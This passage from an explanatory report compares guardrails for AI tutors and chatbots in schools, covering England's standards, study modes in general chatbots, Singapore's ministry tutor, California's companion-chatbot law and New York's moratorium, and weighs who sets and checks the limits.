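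Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, acknowledges that AI used "in a casual way", without oversight from teachers, can hold back students' progress. Microsoft's approach thus leaves educators to set the pedagogical limits. But the middle-school workshop showed that a chatbot may not follow the limits teachers write.

Microsoft presents the standards as a stopgap until lawmakers write rules for AI in schools. Some general laws already apply. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs. As enacted, it requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A general chatbot that a pupil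 confides in could fall under the law, but a tutor that discusses only fractions probably would not. The law has no rule about chatbots doing students' homework.

*Preparing Our Schools* (2026), from the education advocacy group ExcelinEd, promotes a more specific model policy for states and districts. Among other things, the policy would require AI providers to follow federal privacy and internet-safety laws and forbid them to sell students' personal information or train models on it. It would be binding only where a state or district adopts it.

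### Study modes in general chatbots

Outside school, pupils mostly use general chatbots, and the largest companies have added a teaching mode to theirs. In this mode the chatbot breaks a problem into steps, asks questions and gives hints instead of going straight to the answer. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini a week later. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and extended it to other users that summer.

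Study mode uses the same model as the ordinary chatbot. OpenAI said at launch that it ran on custom system instructions written with teachers and other experts, and warned that its behaviour could be inconsistent from one conversation to another. It is therefore the easiest kind of pedagogical guardrail to build, a system prompt, and it has no teacher's notes on the particular exercise. It is not a content guardrail, so the word "study" gives parents no reason to assume that it filters more than the ordinary chatbot does.

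Students could turn study mode on or off at any point in a conversation, and at launch OpenAI gave parents and schools no way to lock it on. A school that plans to rely on any of these modes should sign in as a pupil, ask for the answer several times, and then open a new chat to see whether the limit still holds. It should repeat the check when the company changes the model.

A mode that students can leave with one click resembles the "See Solution" button, except that no teacher sees the click when a student uses a private account. A school product with such a mode would not meet the English standards, which call for friction, or a teacher's approval, before a pupil can switch from a coaching mode to one that gives full solutions more readily. University instructors interviewed in China also wanted limits on by default.

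Still, a study mode can work well for students who stay in it, as Guided Learning seems to have done in supervised lessons in Sierra Leone. A pupil doing homework alone the night before it is due has much more reason to switch the mode off.

### Who decides, and who checks

Singapore's government has gone further than England's by providing an AI tutor itself. A reader's letter in The Straits Times' *Forum* (2026) describes the Learning Assistant on the education ministry's online platform. The tool prompts pupils to think instead of just giving answers, a teacher has to activate it, and the number of interactions can be capped. The letter calls these safeguards sensible but says they "describe intentions rather than outcomes". In February the education minister had said the ministry had no Singaporean data on whether AI erodes pupils' thinking and was studying the question.

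| Approach | Who decides | Pedagogical guardrail | Content guardrail | Access limit | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English standards | Government sets them, schools choose products | Hints first, solution after an attempt | Filters, alerts to school staff | Time limits by default | Mostly by the supplier |
| Singapore's tutor | Ministry, then the teacher | Prompts pupils to think | Not described in the letter | Teacher activation, cap on interactions | By the ministry, which runs the platform |
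| Union standards adopted by Microsoft | Union and company, then the district | None reported | No companion-style chatbots | None reported | By the district, which can end the contract |
| New York moratorium | City | Not needed | Not needed | No student-facing AI up to middle school, for a year | By the city, in school only |
| California's law | State | None | Procedure for suicidal users | Break reminders for minors | Partly through lawsuits |
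| ChatGPT's study mode, as launched | Company, then the student | Questions and hints | Only what ChatGPT already has | None | By nobody outside the company |

The limits schools can most easily enforce are also the narrowest. A district can sue Microsoft over a late breach notice because the 72-hour deadline is easy to check. A school in England that suspects its tutor of giving solutions too readily can cite only an expectation, and would first have to argue about what counts as a genuine attempt. Pedagogical guardrails may always be harder to write into a contract, but a supplier could agree to a measurable target, such as the share of replies in a standard set of test conversations that give a complete solution. Researchers have already measured this for StudyChat and PeteChat.

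### Large suppliers and small ones

Detailed standards could favor the biggest companies. England's standards call for continuing monitoring by experts in child development, a published plan for assessing the product's effects on children, and moderation that works across languages and images. Few of the instructors who built their own tools in the 19-university trial could have done all this, although their tools raised exam scores. Smaller suppliers can leave some of the requirements to the company that makes the underlying model, which saves work but makes them more dependent on that company.

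Companies have also helped write the rules. The education secretary said in *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that the Department for Education had worked with firms such as Google and Microsoft on the original framework. Teachmate says its chief executive and chief technology officer helped the department refine the standards. Consulting suppliers makes sense because they know what is technically feasible, but they also benefit from standards that their products already meet.

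Without rules, however, a large supplier can set the terms alone. Google, the leading supplier of education technology in US schools, told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Los Angeles had disabled AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. In the week of Microsoft's announcement, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A district that can't refuse one feature without losing another has little choice about guardrails. The worry about entrenching large companies is therefore more a reason to write rules that small suppliers can afford to meet than a reason to have none.

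### Unsupervised AI at home

School rules mostly cover only school accounts. England's filtering standards apply on a pupil's personal phone only while the pupil is using a school account, and New York's moratorium doesn't stop an eleven-year-old from opening ChatGPT in the evening. Many pupils already use AI for homework, so if a school withdraws its tutor with guardrails, some of them will probably turn to tools with weaker limits and no teacher watching.

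An older finding about web filters supports this. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) quotes a 2010 conclusion by Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, that pupils in schools with "locked down" systems were more vulnerable than those in schools with "managed" ones because they had too few chances to learn to assess risks themselves. Websites in 2010 were very different from a chatbot that responds to pupils, so the finding is only a reason to take seriously the possibility that locked-down tutors would have the same effect.

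On present evidence, however, pupils in the younger grades may lose little from a one-year pause, at least in mathematics. The trial in Tennessee's middle schools, the closest evidence to New York's situation, found only a small and uncertain gain from practice software with a guarded tutor. The city will learn from the pause only if officials compare schools, for example by letting a randomly chosen group bring tutors back first and testing pupils without AI at every school.

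### Safe content and lost learning

Until January 2026 the English standards, like the American contract terms, had rules about harmful content and data but no section on what pupils learn. The education secretary said the additions made that month would "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". Concern has grown since. In October Ian Bauckham, head of the exams regulator Ofqual, called the "outsourcing" of students' thinking to AI an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026).

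However, a rule about hints doesn't guarantee that pupils learn. The Turkish tutor would have met most of the expectations about withholding answers, but its pupils did no better in the exam than classmates who used a textbook. The department asks developers to publish the outcome measures they plan to use, but its section on cognitive development doesn't require a test of what pupils can do without the tutor. A supplier could satisfy it with figures for time spent or exercises completed.
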